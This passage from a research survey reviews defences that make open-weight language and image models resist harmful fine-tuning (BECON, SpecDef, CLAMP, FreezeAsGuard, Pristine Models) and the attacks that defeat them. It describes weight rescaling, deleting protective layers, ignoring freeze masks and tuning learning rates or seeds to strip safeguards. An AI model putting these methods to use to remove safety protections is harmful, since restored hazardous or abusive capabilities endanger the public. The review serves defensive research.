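Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains. Let $L$ be that loss, $L^\star$ its minimum and $\theta_i$ the weights after $i$ steps. Write $\Delta_i$ for the remaining loss $L(\theta_i) - L^\star$, $G_i$ for the length of the gradient at $\theta_i$, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $r$ for $1 - 1/\kappa$. For very small learning rates, they obtain

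$$\Delta_{t+1} \geq r^{t+1}\Delta_0 - \frac{\eta\,(2 - \eta\,\sigma_{\min})}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r^{t-i}\, G_i^2$$

A high condition number $\kappa$ keeps the bound's first term large. But the second term subtracts the squared gradients along the fine-tuning path, so large gradients can make the bound useless however high $\kappa$ is. A similar bound covers larger learning rates, with the exponents tripled. To keep fine-tuning slow, the defender needs both a high condition number and small gradients on harmful data, which means placing the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss.

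Small gradients alone could be dangerous, because the loss is also flat at the bottom of the valley, where the model is already good at the harmful task. Under the same assumptions, the remaining loss satisfies

$$L(\theta) - L^\star \leq \frac{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}$$

If the gradient has length 0.1 and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, the harmful loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, so the attacker has almost finished. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.0001, the same gradient allows the loss to be up to 50 above its minimum. The loss can therefore plateau far above its minimum only if it curves very gently in some direction, which is one way to get a high condition number.

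### BECON

The algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues derive from this is called BECON. To promote a plateau, it takes one imaginary attack step of fixed length $\rho$ along the harmful gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\, \frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{plateau}} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\left(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})\right)$$

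$L_H$ is the harmful loss, $\ell_i$ is the loss on harmful example $i$, and $B$ is the batch size. The bracket measures how much the step would help the attacker on example $i$. For a short step, the average improvement is about $\rho \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert$, so making the step less useful means making the gradient smaller. The weights $w_i$ are larger for examples whose loss changes more. If the contrast setting is 0.1 and the loss changes by 0.1 on one example and 0.3 on another, the second gets 88% of the weight.

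Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impractical, so BECON estimates curvature from gradients. It splits a batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and calculates the average gradient $g_k$ of each one. Under an approximation, the largest $\lVert g_k \rVert^2$ gives a lower bound on the sharpest curvature, up to a constant, and the smallest gives an upper bound on the gentlest. The full objective is

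$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ trains the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. The first and last of the added terms partly conflict. One rewards small harmful gradients, while the other rewards a large gradient for at least one group of harmful examples, so the result depends on the balance between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_3$.

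Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON only on language models. In one experiment, a customer of a fine-tuning service submitted 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, to train Llama-2-7B on school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the harmful score (the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags) was 23.9% with ordinary safety training. The curvature terms alone lowered it to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%, so steepness mattered more than conditioning in this test.

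An attacker who downloads the weights can train on purely harmful data for as long as they like. The next table gives harmful scores for that case, again using Llama-2-7B and LoRA, and includes the older defences TAR and RepNoise.

| Passes through the attacker's data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
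| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON gave by far the best protection in short attacks, but almost none of that advantage was left after 100 passes. Higher learning rates also weakened it. Its harmful score rose from 1.0% to 34.3% when the learning rate increased from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and to 47.9% when that rate was doubled. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which fits these figures better than their claim that it continues to resist many of the stronger attacks.

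The theory may also overestimate how much a plateau hinders a real attacker. It assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, where a small gradient produces a small step. These attacks used AdamW, whose steps don't shrink in that way. AdamW is a variant of the Adam optimizer that helped attackers escape SOPHON's protection.

The protection moderately reduced the model's performance for ordinary users. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. After benign fine-tuning, the protected model did better than the original at sorting news articles (88.5% against 84.1%) but worse at mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%). These figures don't predict what would happen to a diffusion model, whose loss and training data are very different.

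### Rescaling the weights

Curvature has another weakness as protection, because it depends on how the weights represent the model's function as well as on the function itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence based on this dependence and proves a limit on that defence.

They see three ways to slow an attacker's gradient descent. One is to trap training in a bad local minimum, but such minima seem to be rare in deep networks and are hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. Another is to move the released weights far from the attacker's goal, but pretrained weights are usually close to good solutions for many tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have worked poorly. The remaining option is to make the curvature of the loss sharper, which forces the attacker to use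 a smaller learning rate.

Their method, SpecDef, sharpens the curvature without changing the model's output:

1. Select some layers and split each weight matrix into its singular values and directions.
2. Multiply the largest singular values by a large number $\alpha$.
3. Insert an extra linear layer that divides by $\alpha$ in the same directions.

Consider a layer with weights $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and uncorrelated, unit-variance inputs. With $\alpha = 1000$, SpecDef replaces it with $W' = \mathrm{diag}(3000, 1)$, followed by $C = \mathrm{diag}(0.001, 1)$. The product $CW'$ is still $W$, so every output stays the same. But a small change to the first entry of $C$ affects the output 3,000 times as much as the same change to the first entry of $W$, which raises the largest curvature of a squared-error loss from 1 to about 9,000,000. On the original layer, one gradient step with a learning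 rate of 1 would correct an error in the second output. On the new pair, the learning rate has to be around 1/9,000,000, and halving that error takes about three million steps.

SpecDef is also quick to apply. Rosati and colleagues report that modifying ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model with about 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds. But the method slows training on all data, so it would obstruct the dog owner as much as the forger. It therefore fails the requirement that benign customization still work.

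An attacker can also undo the defence. Since nothing separates $C$ and $W'$, multiplying them gives back the original layer. Hiding the transformation better may not help, because Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast convergence for a broad class of such methods, including their own, while increasing model size only linearly. Their attack lowers the curvature again with the same kind of rescaling the defence uses, which leaves the model's function unchanged.

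In the linear examples for CONDNUM, the attacker only has to rescale the features to undo the immunization. With the harmful data $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the immunized extractor gave the attacker a Hessian of $\mathrm{diag}(0.02, 1)$, which has a condition number of 50. If the attacker multiplies the first feature by $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ before training, the Hessian becomes the identity matrix, and the condition number drops to 1. In general, the attacker can calculate the right rescaling from the harmful data and insert it as an extra matrix between the extractor and the linear layer.

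Plateaus may not be safe from this either. If an attacker replaces a weight $w$ with $10v$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is ten times the gradient with respect to $w$, so the same plateau is steeper in $v$. Rosati and colleagues conclude that overcoming the limit will require methods that aren't equivalent to controlling the convergence rate.

They still see a use for slower training when nobody is trying to defeat the protection, such as when a user accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. Delay helps less against a determined attacker, partly because better optimizers reduce it. With Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, the number of steps in the standard guarantee grows only with the square root of the largest curvature, so increasing that curvature 100 times increases the number of steps only tenfold.

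The attacker's learning rate can matter just as much. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rosati and colleagues tried to restore knowledge of hazardous biology to a model protected with TAR. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, but at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ it reached 60.9% in about 126 steps.

### Traps and contracting steps

Both CONDNUM and BECON shape the loss around the released weights, and a long attack can leave that region. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, from 2025, raises this objection to condition-number methods and proposes steering harmful training into a minimum where the harmful loss is still high. Its objective limits the drop in harmful loss over several attack steps to the amount expected from the local geometry. Rosati and colleagues consider defences based on bad local minima easy to defeat, though their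 argument doesn't prove that a useful one is impossible.

Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* that existing methods simulate short attacks, while real users run thousands of updates. Their method, CLAMP, trains the released weights so that harmful fine-tuning becomes locally contractive, meaning each of the attacker's updates is smaller than the one before.

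Contraction lets a defender estimate the result of a long attack from a short simulation. Suppose the first update moves the weights by a distance $s$, and each later update is at most $q$ times as long as the previous one, with $q$ below 1. However long the attacker trains, the total distance is at most

$$s + sq + sq^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1 - q}$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $q = 0.9$, the weights never move further than 0.1. CLAMP uses a similar closed-form bound for the steps after those it simulates. Its bi-level objective minimizes the total improvement the attacker can expect over infinitely many steps, counting from the first. A second penalty increases the curvature along the directions in which harmful training would descend, without computing the Hessian.

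The strength of such a bound depends heavily on $q$. The limit in the example is 1 when $q$ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.999, so a small error in estimating the contraction can greatly overestimate the barrier. The contraction also holds only locally, and an attacker whose first steps are large enough may leave the region where the bound applies.

Shrinking updates don't necessarily hinder the attacker, since updates also shrink when training succeeds and nears a minimum. In the example with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, each change to $b$ is 1% smaller than the last, yet $b$ still converges to its best value. CLAMP therefore has to make the updates shrink while the harmful loss is still high, which is why its objective also minimizes the attacker's expected improvement.

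Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long fine-tuning on image classifiers, generative models and autoregressive models (which produce text one piece at a time), and that it preserves benign customization. Li and colleagues, including Chris Thomas, who also worked on CLAMP, ran the method themselves on diffusion models, using the attack settings of the original studies. The table shows the average SGR, in percent, when the attacker used LoRA to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 an artist's style.

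| Artist | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.6 | 40.1 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 37.2 |

CLAMP averaged 29.5%, compared with 20.0% for IMMA, but the whole advantage came from three of the five artists. The two methods were nearly equal for Van Gogh and Kilian Eng. The protection also shrank when Li and colleagues changed the attacker's settings. This attacker made at most 50 passes through 20 pictures, or 1,000 steps, which is too few to test the claim that CLAMP holds for thousands of steps.

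## 2024–2026: frozen weights and cleaner training data

The methods from IMMA to CLAMP leave every weight trainable and rely on the released weight values to hinder an attacker. FreezeAsGuard instead limits which weights a user trains, and Pristine Models changes what the model initially learns.

### Choosing what to freeze

A diffusion model's weights are stored in arrays called tensors, and the denoiser has at least several hundred of them. Fine-tuning normally adjusts them all. In *FreezeAsGuard*, Huang, Wang and Gao (2024) look for tensors that an attacker needs to adjust but other users don't. The developer then asks everyone to keep those tensors frozen at their original values.

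The selection is a list of numbers called a mask, with one number $m_i$ per tensor. A value of 1 means frozen and 0 means trainable. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned ones, the user ends up with

$$\theta(m) = m \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{\text{ft}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each tensor by its own number. The developer searches for the mask by bi-level optimization:

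1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on both forbidden and permitted pictures, and start with almost nothing frozen.
2. Train the copy on both kinds of picture for about ten more steps, with the current mask in force.
3. Draw new pictures and adjust the mask to raise the loss on the forbidden ones and lower it on the permitted ones. An extra penalty keeps the share of frozen tensors close to a chosen value $\rho$.
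4. Return to step 2, carrying over the trained weights.
5. At the end, round every $m_i$ to 0 or 1.

During the search, the numbers can lie between 0 and 1, so that the algorithm can compute gradients. Leaving aside the penalty on the frozen share, the gradient for one tensor is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{upper}}}{\partial m_i} = \left\langle \frac{\partial L_{\text{upper}}}{\partial \theta_i},\; \theta_{\text{pre},i} - \theta_{\text{ft},i} \right\rangle, \qquad L_{\text{upper}} = -\lambda_1 L_{\text{forbidden}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{permitted}}$$

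This estimates the effect of resetting the tensor to its original value. Suppose both $\lambda$ weights are 1 and resetting a tensor would raise the forbidden loss by 0.05 and the permitted loss by 0.01. $L_{\text{upper}}$ would fall by 0.04, so the search would move towards freezing that tensor. If resetting another tensor would raise the forbidden loss by 0.03 and the permitted loss by 0.06, $L_{\text{upper}}$ would rise by 0.03, and the tensor would stay trainable even though training it also helps the attacker.

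FreezeAsGuard leaves the published weights unchanged, so unlike IMMA, it doesn't degrade ordinary pictures. It also isn't immunization in the strict sense, because nothing in the downloaded file resists training.

### Faces of public figures

For the main experiment, Huang, Wang and Gao collected 8,703 photographs of 25 public figures. They labeled ten people forbidden and ten permitted, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps. The developer and the attacker used different photographs of the same people.

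They measured likeness with face-recognition networks, because general-purpose measures don't distinguish similar faces well. In the table, a larger face distance means a weaker likeness. In one of their examples, LPIPS gave similar scores to two pictures in visibly different painting styles, which is a reason for caution about the LPIPS-based SGRs for IMMA and MIMA. For the human ratings, 16 students judged on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely a picture was to show the same person as a real photograph.

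| Fine-tuning | Face distance, forbidden | Face distance, permitted | Human rating, forbidden | Human rating, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tensors, original model | 0.436 | 0.436 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| All tensors, after UCE | 0.445 | 0.442 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| All tensors, after IMMA | 0.467 | 0.462 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Random 30% frozen | 0.429 | 0.429 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| FreezeAsGuard, 30% frozen | 0.482 | 0.449 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
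| FreezeAsGuard, 50% frozen | 0.530 | 0.499 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

When 30% of the tensors are frozen, it clearly matters which ones. Freezing a random 30% didn't increase the face distance, while FreezeAsGuard's selection lowered the rating for forbidden faces by 3.1 points and for permitted faces by only 0.7. The pictures often kept the right posture and background but had a stretched face, and one prompt for the footballer Lionel Messi produced a cartoon.

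The face distances show a much smaller effect. Before fine-tuning, the face distance was 0.96. Unrestricted fine-tuning reduced it by 0.524, and fine-tuning with 30% of the tensors frozen reduced it by 0.478, or 91% as much. A face-recognition system might therefore still match many of the pictures to the target. The mean human rating of 3.6, just below the middle of the scale, also doesn't support the claim that the people are unrecognizable.

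Huang and colleagues summarize their results as up to 37% stronger protection than competing methods, with less than 5% harm to permitted uses. The two figures seem to come from different settings. On a second face-recognition network, the distance for forbidden faces was 37% higher than UCE's when half the tensors were frozen, but the distance for permitted faces also rose by 16%. With 30% frozen, where the harm to permitted uses was about 5% or less, the forbidden distance was 9% above UCE's and only 2% above IMMA's.

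Against this attack, which trained the whole denoiser, IMMA increased the distance by 7% for forbidden people and 6% for permitted ones. Its protection was therefore barely selective for faces in this test, which comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

The protection weakened as the list of forbidden people grew. With 30% of the tensors frozen, the face distance for forbidden people was 18% higher than under unrestricted fine-tuning when the list had two names, 12% higher with five and 11% higher with ten. The tensors that matter differ from person to person, so the names on a longer list have to share the same quota of frozen tensors. A developer could raise the quota, but the results at 50% show that this quickly affects permitted faces.

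### Artists and explicit pictures

Preventing a model from copying an artist's style required freezing more of it. Huang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and pictures by digital artists, with one artist forbidden and another permitted. Freezing 30% of the tensors barely affected the ratings. Freezing 70% lowered the average rating for the forbidden artist from 5.9 to 1.7, but also lowered it for the permitted artist from 5.4 to 3.8. The measured stylistic distance from the original artworks rose by 47% for the forbidden artist and 12% for the permitted one.

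This protects strongly against the forbidden style, but the permitted artist's loss is well above the 5% in the paper's summary. IMMA left the permitted artist's rating almost unchanged, at 5.1, but lowered the forbidden artist's rating only to 4.6. Protection held up better for styles than for faces as the forbidden list grew. With three forbidden artists, the style distance was still 49% above that of unrestricted fine-tuning.

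For explicit content, the attacker fine-tuned on captioned nude photographs for 5,000 steps. The score below is the sum of NudeNet's probabilities for five kinds of exposed body part. The last column measures how well logos match their prompts after benign fine-tuning on logos.

| Fine-tuning | Nudity score | Logo CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| All tensors, original model | 1.29 | 32.79 |
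| All tensors, after UCE | 1.20 | 30.07 |
| All tensors, after IMMA | 1.17 | 28.71 |
| FreezeAsGuard, 70% frozen | 0.87 | 31.56 |

Freezing 70% of the tensors roughly halved the increase in the nudity score, but the score still ended up almost twice as high as before the attack. Some sample pictures show clothed people or crop out the nudity. The benign test is easy because logos have little in common with bodies.

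### Who keeps the tensors frozen?

In every FreezeAsGuard result, the attacker follows the mask, while the attackers in the UCE and IMMA rows could train all the weights, so the comparison is uneven. Since the published weights are the original ones, an attacker who ignores the mask gets the result in the first row of the portrait table, with a human rating of 6.7 out of 7.

Freezing is a setting in the training program, and anyone who runs that program can change it. In an earlier version of *FreezeAsGuard*, Huang and Gao (2024) write that the developer can enforce freezing through its own fine-tuning software. In the later version, they rely on the developer's instructions instead, because they say most people who misuse image models aren't professionals and follow the instructions. That may be true of many, but the paper gives no evidence of how many would comply. The rest could avoid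 the freezing by using a single altered script that someone had posted online.

The other incentive is that training uses less memory and time. With 30% of the tensors frozen, memory use fell from 18.3 to 14.2 GB and the time per step from 1.17 to 1.02 seconds. Obeying the mask would save about five minutes over the 2,000 steps of the portrait attack. The most prominent figure, a 48% reduction in memory use, requires freezing 80% of the tensors, far above the 30% that Huang and colleagues recommend for faces.

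The saving also looks less attractive next to LoRA, which Huang and Gao mention as a common way to reduce memory use. They leave LoRA out of their experiments because full fine-tuning gives the attacker more trainable weights and is therefore harder to defend against. But because LoRA trains only added matrices, a user can follow the mask exactly and still change what every layer does. The developer would therefore also have to ask users not to attach LoRA matrices to the masked tensors.

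Huang and colleagues call their protection irreversible, but it is irreversible only while someone other than the attacker controls the training. A company could enforce the mask on its own servers, as it could with projected gradients, but a user who has downloaded the weights can ignore it. IMMA's protection against faces was weak in this experiment, but the attacker couldn't simply switch it off.

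### Releasing only part of a model openly

A developer could try to avoid relying on the user's cooperation by making part of the model impossible to change. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for language models. Users can train most of the weights, but the provider protects a small part by freezing it, encrypting it or fusing it with other computations. The protected part keeps the training signal of harmful examples from reaching the earlier layers. An adapter placed right after the protected part cancels that part's effect on the model's normal output.

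*Gradient Immunity* excludes from its threat model attackers who delete, bypass, replace or independently retrain the protected part, arguing that such attacks would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The exclusion may be reasonable where encryption or another barrier actually protects that part.

The exclusion leaves out the most obvious attack on fully open weights. The protective layer and its adapter together barely change the output, so an attacker can delete both, recover nearly the original model, and train it normally. Deleting them takes a few lines of code and no training data. SpecDef's extra layer has a similar weakness.

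Results obtained under this exclusion are therefore weak evidence about a model like Stable Diffusion, whose users can replace any component. A protected component would have to run on every user's computer without the user being able to copy or bypass it. *Gradient Immunity* evaluates the blocking mechanism and doesn't claim to provide a finished form of that protection. A developer who did provide it would also prevent outside researchers from examining and modifying the whole model, as they can with open weights.

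### Separating concepts during pretraining

A developer can also avoid teaching the model a forbidden concept. The simplest way is to remove all pictures of it from the training data, but those pictures also contain useful information. A photograph of a rifle on a beach, for example, shows how metal reflects sunlight and how sand looks in shadow. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to keep that information while confining the concept to a removable part of the network.

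Their method replaces each attention layer with three parallel branches, called safe, unsafe and shared. A language model first splits every caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. For a picture without a forbidden concept, the first part goes to the safe branch instead. With $x$ as the network's representation of the picture, each layer computes

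$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

where "mode" is either the safe or the unsafe branch, depending on the picture. Training uses the ordinary generative loss. Afterwards, the developer removes the unsafe branch and keeps everything else.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues illustrated the aim with a small experiment on handwritten digits. They treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and included thick strokes only in the unsafe digits. The training data contained no thick 3s, but after the unsafe branch was removed, the model could generate one because the shared branch had learned thickness. It no longer generated the digits from 5 to 9.

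### Pristine Models against concept erasure

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Sundara Rajan and colleagues allowed 131 categories, nearly all dogs and related animals, and treated the other 869 as restricted. They trained a denoiser from scratch, using Stable Diffusion's design, and used an image classifier to check whether the pictures showed the requested category. For comparison, they took a model trained on all the data and applied four existing methods for removing or suppressing concepts.

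Balanced accuracy combines success on the permitted categories, $a$, with failure on the restricted ones. If the model draws a restricted category in a share $u$ of attempts, the score is

$$\frac{2a(1-u)}{a + (1-u)}$$

The table includes UCE, the best of the four existing methods by this score. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its whole prompt. VQAScore and FID (lower is better) cover only permitted categories.

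| Model | Permitted categories drawn | Restricted categories drawn | Balanced accuracy | VQAScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all data | 82% | 67% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 7.92 |
| Trained on permitted data only | 80% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 10.72 |
| All data, then UCE | 79% | 7% | 0.85 | 0.31 | 12.43 |
| Pristine | 81% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.63 | 8.35 |

Pristine beat UCE on every measure in the table. But UCE edits a finished model, while Pristine needs a new round of pretraining and a list of restricted concepts beforehand. The comparison also involved erasing 869 of 1,000 categories, far more than most developers would use an editing method to erase, so the result may not hold for a short list of forbidden concepts.

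The more important comparison is with a model trained only on permitted data. It scored 0.88 on balanced accuracy, so the separate branches barely improved that measure. They mainly improved image quality, with a lower FID and pictures that matched their prompts much better. Pristine has more weights than the ordinary model, but with another network design, giving the permitted-only model a similar number of weights didn't close the gap.

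The 0% result applies to prompts that name the restricted category. When prompts described the category without naming it, for example by describing a ladybird as a small red beetle with black spots, the rate was 2.8%. The rate was also 2.8% for the model trained only on permitted data, and 32.3% for the model trained on all the data.

The separation was less clean on CC12M, a larger and more varied collection of captioned pictures. The 11 restricted categories, which included firearms, children, copyrighted characters and famous artworks, covered about 38% of the collection. This version used only a shared branch and an unsafe branch.

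| Training on CC12M | Restricted concepts drawn on request | Prompt-following score (DPG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| Permitted data only | 5.9% | 79.3 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.3 |

Pristine recovered 61% of the lost prompt-following score, but only 29% of the loss on a second benchmark, PRISM-Bench. It drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the model that had never trained on them. The measured rates may understate how often all three models drew restricted concepts, because the automatic judge was instructed to reject malformed or unpleasant pictures. A badly drawn but recognizable picture of Batman could therefore count as a success for the defence.

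### Can fine-tuning teach the missing concept?

Sundara Rajan and colleagues didn't test this. They measured what the model generates after pretraining, and they present the method as a complement to later erasure and filters rather than as protection against fine-tuning.

The developer would at least have to delete the unsafe branch before publishing the weights, because an attacker who downloaded it could switch it back on without training anything. On ImageNet, switching it back on raised the rate of restricted pictures from 0% to 42%.

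An attacker without the branch can still build on what the rest of the model has learned. Sundara Rajan and colleagues want the model to forget Batman as a whole, but not masks, capes or suits. The shared attention branch and all the layers outside attention have also trained on the restricted pictures. DreamBooth might need only a few captioned pictures to connect these remaining features to a new word. The attacker could also train a new branch to replace the missing one. Because Pristine preserves more useful knowledge than a model trained only on permitted pictures, it might be easier to attack.

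Leaving a concept out of the training data may still make an attack require more training. In FreezeAsGuard, Huang and colleagues had the attacker train for 5,000 steps on explicit pictures, compared with 2,000 on faces and artworks, because Stable Diffusion initially had limited knowledge of explicit content. The difference is only weak evidence, since they chose these numbers to get good pictures and didn't measure the minimum for each task. The model's limited knowledge also didn't stop the attack.

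A direct test would run the same LoRA or DreamBooth attack on a model trained on everything, one trained only on permitted data, and a Pristine model, then count the steps and images each attack needs. An immunized Pristine model could be tested as a fourth case. A Pristine model might be a better starting point for IMMA than an erased model because it might retain less of the forbidden concept for an attack to recover.

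## 2024–2026: attackers the defender did not simulate

An immunized model has to withstand attackers who use images and training programs its developer has never seen. Before release, the developer can train it only against simulated attackers. IMMA simulates one attacker, and its objective doesn't reward resistance to any others.

Write $U(A(\theta, D))$ for the likeness an attacker achieves by applying a training procedure $A$ to the released weights $\theta$ with data $D$. A defender who simulates the procedure $A_0$ with the data $D_0$ looks for

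$$\arg\min_\theta\; U\big(A_0(\theta, D_0)\big)$$

But harmful fine-tuning should fail whatever feasible data and method the attacker picks, which calls for

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \max_{A,\,D}\; U\big(A(\theta, D)\big)$$

These problems can have different solutions. Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a model. In version 1, the simulated attacker reaches a likeness of 0.30, and an attacker with other training settings reaches 0.60. In version 2, they reach 0.40 and 0.45. A developer who immunizes against only the simulated attacker would choose version 1, but an attacker who can choose between these settings would reach 0.60 on version 1 and only 0.45 on version 2. SOPHON and ResAlign reduce this risk by drawing the simulated attacker's settings at random, but only from a range that the developer chose.

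### An earlier warning from language models

Researchers studying language models found this problem first. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR (introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). For RepNoise, they used the released weights and the original code and attack settings, and varied only the order of the attacker's training examples between runs. At two learning rates, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The original test had used the same order every time, so repeating it could not have revealed this weakness.

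TAR had a similar weakness. Its designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, accuracy exceeded 60%, close to the original model's. Part of TAR's success seems to have come from unstable training at the start of an attack, and most of the protection disappeared when training was stable.

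TAR's main reported result also made the defence look stronger because it was an average over 28 attacks, whereas a real attacker can pick the one that works best. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA and largely broke the protection, but they counted for only 7% of the average.

*Representation Noising* acknowledges that RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed. At the same learning rate, it held for three passes through the harmful data with one seed and failed after one pass with another. Nguyen and colleagues later found that changing the seed reversed the ranking of RepNoise and their own method, BECON. In their first run, RepNoise had a harmful score of 15.7 after 20 passes, against 27.5 for BECON. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times.

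*TamperBench* (2026), a system for testing language models against fine-tuning, found that defences largely fail against full-strength LoRA attacks. They did better, though unevenly, against a short attack with mostly harmless data. The Booster defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Some attackers may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used known methods that involve no training to raise attack success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

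### What a fair test needs

What a test should vary depends on who runs the training. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common setting for language models, in which a customer uploads data to a company but does not control how the company trains on it. A defense test for that setting may only need to vary the data. Someone who has downloaded an image model also chooses the optimizer, the number of steps and the starting weights, so the test has to vary those as well.

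Huang, Hu and colleagues also point out that a defence means little if the defender already has the attacker's data. In Zheng and Yeh's relearning tests of IMMA, the defender technically did not have the attacker's images, but both sides' images came from the same generator and prompt.

Testing a defence against a single training method can be misleading. When Hong and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a SOPHON-protected classifier, its accuracy in the restricted domain didn't rise, but retraining every layer broke the protection. The length of the attack matters just as much, since a defence like BECON can hold for five passes through the attacker's data and fail by 100.

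Each altered attack should also be run on an unprotected model as a control. Suppose a change of settings raises the likeness from 0.50 to 0.60 on an immunized model and from 0.60 to 0.80 on an unprotected one. The attacker has gained, yet the SGR has risen from 17% to 25%. Without the control, a researcher might conclude that the new settings had defeated the immunization, when they strengthen the attack on unprotected models too. A fair test also reports the likeness, because the attacker's gain can't be seen from the SGR alone.

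Qi and colleagues ask for attacks designed against the particular defence, repeated runs with different seeds, and several measures of both safety and usefulness. They don't require a defence to stop every attacker, and they mention the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similarly limited claim for an immunized model would specify the kind of data, the training methods and the number of steps it can withstand. The tester would have to search for the strongest attack within those limits.

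### The November 2026 evaluation

Li and colleagues applied many of these standards to immunized image models. They tested IMMA and CLAMP on five artists' styles, and MIMA on four groups of two or three artists, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For image classification, they tested CONDNUM and CLAMP on a ResNet-18. The four harmful tasks used two image collections of vehicle models, one of dishes and one of flowers. They also tested CLAMP on three small language models. They used each method's official code or weights.

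In the tests on single styles, the attacker trained LoRA matrices on 20 pictures. Li and colleagues measured likeness at five points during training and averaged the SGR over those points and over CLIP, DINO and 1 − LPIPS. They began with an attacker who used the method's original test settings, then changed one part of the attack at a time. For comparison, they also ran each attack on a model without immunization. For MIMA, that model had already been through concept erasure, so the SGR measures only what immunization adds to the erasure.

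The attacker changed the data, the training settings, or the starting weights. The attacker could train on pictures of the same style from another image generator, use different captions, or alter the pictures slightly. Some alterations were random, and others of the same strength were computed using the immunized model's weights. The training settings varied were the learning rate and the size of the LoRA matrices. The attacker could also rewrite the released weights before training without changing the model's output. Rosati and colleagues had already argued that changes of this kind can undo protection based on curvature.

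The table shows the average SGR over the five artists, in percent. The last column shows how many of the ten cases (five artists under two methods) lost protection, meaning that their SGR was below zero or within one standard deviation of zero.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP | Protection gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Data: pictures from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 | 0 |
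| Data: different captions | 9.1 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Data: random alterations | 16.3 | 26.3 | 0 |
| Data: alterations based on the model | 12.6 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Data: three changes combined | 6.2 | 15.5 | 1 |
| Training settings: learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 | 3 |
| Starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 | 1 |

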